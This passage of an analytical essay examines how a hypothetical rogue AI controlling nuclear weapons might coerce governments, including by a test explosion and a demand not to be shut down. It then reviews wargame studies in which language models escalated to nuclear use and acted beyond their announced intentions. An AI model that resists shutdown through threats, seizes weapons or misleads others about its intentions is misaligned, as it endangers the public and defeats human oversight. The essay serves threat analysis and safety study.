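| It still controls that weapon when the government refuses | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| It uses the weapon after a refusal | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
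| Chance of harm after a refusal (all five multiplied) | 0.019 | 0.045 | 0.104 |

The test makes the government twelve times as confident that the AI had control of a weapon. If the AI has only stolen access to its weapons, the chance of harm after a refusal rises only from 1.9 to 4.5 percent, because the AI has used up one weapon and may soon lose the others. If it physically holds them, the chance rises to 10.4 percent. A government that suspects one kind of control would therefore do well to check before it answers the demand.

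### How an AI differs from a state that tests

Rabinowitz argues that a state shows determination by testing despite sanctions. This argument applies poorly to an AI, which has no exports or foreign loans to lose and no voters whose living standards could fall. Governments could try to cut off its money, electricity and computing power, but they would have reason to do that to any hostile AI that claimed to have nuclear weapons, even without a test. Testing would bring little extra punishment, so accepting that punishment could not make the AI's threat more believable.

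A test would still leave the AI with one fewer weapon and less secrecy. It would show that the AI valued its demand enough to give up a weapon for it, but not that the AI was willing to kill people. Its choice of an empty place might even suggest that it was not.

A harmless explosion could also be meant to win trust, as the Franck committee intended in 1945. But the committee wanted an international agreement to replace the threat, whereas an AI that staged a test to support a demand would keep its weapons while asking for trust.

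Governments would have no diplomatic record by which to judge the AI's promises. American officials distrusted North Korea in 2007, but they had years of agreements and violations to go by. The AI may have behaved well in ordinary use, but an AI hiding its intentions might have done the same, and by this point this one would have turned against its developers. There might also be several copies of the system, and a government would not know whether a promise from one would bind the others.

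The AI might demand that nobody shut it down. Such a demand is formally deterrence, which is usually easier than compellence. But shutting the AI down may be the only reliable way to remove the danger. A government that complied would leave an armed opponent in place and give it time to get more weapons or hide the ones it had.

Under the compliance condition, the loss a government would accept depends on how much it trusts the AI's promise. For the AI that physically holds its weapons, the chance of harm after a refusal is 10.4 percent. If the harm D is 1,000, a government that fully trusted the promise would accept a loss of up to 104 to avoid that harm. If it put the chance of harm after compliance at 8 percent, it would accept a loss of only up to 24. If it expected an AI left running to become more dangerous, and put that chance above 10.4 percent, it would refuse even if complying involved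 no loss.

The AI could make its promise more believable by giving up its weapons in exchange for its survival. It would then have to trust the government not to shut it down. The government could not easily prove that it would keep its word, because it would have good reason to remove a system that had once threatened it.

### Whether an AI with less to lose is more believable

A state that carried out a nuclear threat could lose its cities in retaliation, but an AI has no cities or population to lose. An AI that expected to be shut down anyway might lose nothing by firing, so its threat could be easier to believe than a state's.

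Sechser and Fuhrmann's work gives this argument some support, since they think nuclear threats are most credible when the owner's survival is at stake. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), Kenneth Payne, a specialist in strategy at King's College London, cites survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025). The experiments suggest that people may find a nuclear threat more credible when an automated system backs it, because humans then have less control over whether to carry it out.

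The argument is good as far as resolve goes. In the example, if the AI would use its weapon nine times in ten after a refusal instead of five, the chance of harm would rise from 10.4 to 18.7 percent. The poor record of nuclear coercion by states is a weak guide to such an AI, because much of that record reflects doubts about whether states would carry out their threats.

But having little to lose also weakens the AI's promise not to fire if the government complies. If fear of retaliation could not stop the AI from firing after a refusal, it could not stop the AI after compliance either. The government would also have more reason to attack first, since it could not count on the AI's caution. It would most want to know what the AI hoped to achieve, which it could not learn from the explosion.

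An AI might also have a lot to lose in a nuclear war. The computers it ran on would need electricity, cooling and spare parts, and a war could destroy the power stations and factories that supply them. An AI that wanted to keep existing would therefore have a reason for restraint. That reason would be weaker if it had copies beyond the government's reach or did not mind being destroyed.

### Nuclear crises played by language models

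Researchers have begun to study how large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, behave when they play or advise national leaders in imaginary nuclear crises.

Payne ran the most detailed of these simulations. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one game against itself, which made 21 games and 329 turns in total. Nine games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns, and twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns.

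On each turn both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Neither saw the other's choice until both had decided. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear attack. One was a "nuclear demonstration", which Payne described to the models as an atmospheric test or remote detonation.

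At least one model used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets near the fighting, in 95 percent of the games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two resulted from a rule that occasionally made a nuclear move more extreme than the model had chosen.

Payne also counted how often the opponent de-escalated on the next turn:

| What one side did | Cases | Opponent then de-escalated |
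|---|---|---|
| Any nuclear move, from signalling upwards | 268 | 25% |
| An explicit conditional threat ("if you do X, I will do Y") | 285 | 27% |
| Used tactical nuclear weapons or went further | 28 | 14% |

For the last row, the main text of Payne's paper gives 18 percent, but the detailed count in its appendix is four cases in 28, or 14 percent. Either way, opponents usually held firm or escalated.

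Eight of the 30 options were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture of restraint to surrender, and no model ever chose one, even when de-escalating. The mildest choice any model made was to return its forces to their starting positions, which happened 45 times. Nuclear signalling won no concessions in these games, under the definition used for concessions by states.

Payne does not give a separate success rate for the nuclear demonstration, but he quotes two of Gemini's reactions to nuclear signalling by Claude. In one game, Gemini dismissed Claude's "nuclear theater" and staged its own demonstration. In another, it answered a demonstration with a direct nuclear threat, reasoning that a weaker reply would show Claude's brinkmanship was working. These reactions show how a test can provoke the opponent to match it.

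The scoring may explain much of this stubbornness. On each turn, the side that chose the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead ended the game. A nuclear demonstration could therefore win territory without influencing the opponent, while a model that made a concession would usually lose territory. Human leaders also fear defeat, but they care about other things too, such as their own lives and those of their citizens.

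Payne does not report how often opponents de-escalated after ordinary moves. If they did so a quarter of the time after those too, the nuclear moves had no effect. He acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics on every finding and that newer models may behave differently.

The games also leave out most of what would make an AI's test hard to interpret. The models played recognised governments with known arsenals. Neither side had to work out who had fired a weapon, whether the other side really held more, or whether showing a weapon would lead to its loss. Because a language model played both sides, the games cannot show how a human government would respond. Jensen and colleagues cite an earlier wargame about a crisis between the United States and China, in which models could be more aggressive than national-security experts.

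The results are more useful for judging whether a government could trust an AI's restraint. GPT-5.2 was cautious in games without a deadline and lost all four that it played against other models. With a deadline, it won six of eight and used tactical nuclear weapons in every one. Gemini twice cited GPT-5.2's habit of backing down, shortly before GPT-5.2 destroyed it. A threatened shutdown would also be a deadline, so a government should be wary of relying on an AI's past restraint.

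Claude's announcements were also unreliable. Its actions matched its stated intentions 84 percent of the time at low levels of escalation. At the middle and upper levels, which include nearly all the nuclear options, it went further than announced 60 to 70 percent of the time. Opponents who trusted Claude because its small moves had matched its announcements were therefore unprepared for the large ones.

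Jensen and colleagues used a simpler method with far more data. They gave eight models 151 written scenarios about nuclear policy, varied the countries and the wording, and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. Seven of the eight models recommended these options most often when advising North Korea.

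Those models seem more restrained than Payne's, but they were answering single questions and had no opponent who might take territory from them. For the same reason, the study cannot show whether a threat makes anyone yield. The most important result for a government trying to predict an AI is that all five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation questions, even though only the order of the options changed between attempts.

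The language of the question can matter too. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) put nine models in charge of a fictional country that was competing with a neighbour for a resource. Only the model's country had nuclear weapons, and launching them destroyed the neighbour and won the game. In the final round, every model faced the same situation and only the language changed. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a strike, but all nine took part when the same decision was a move in an academic game.
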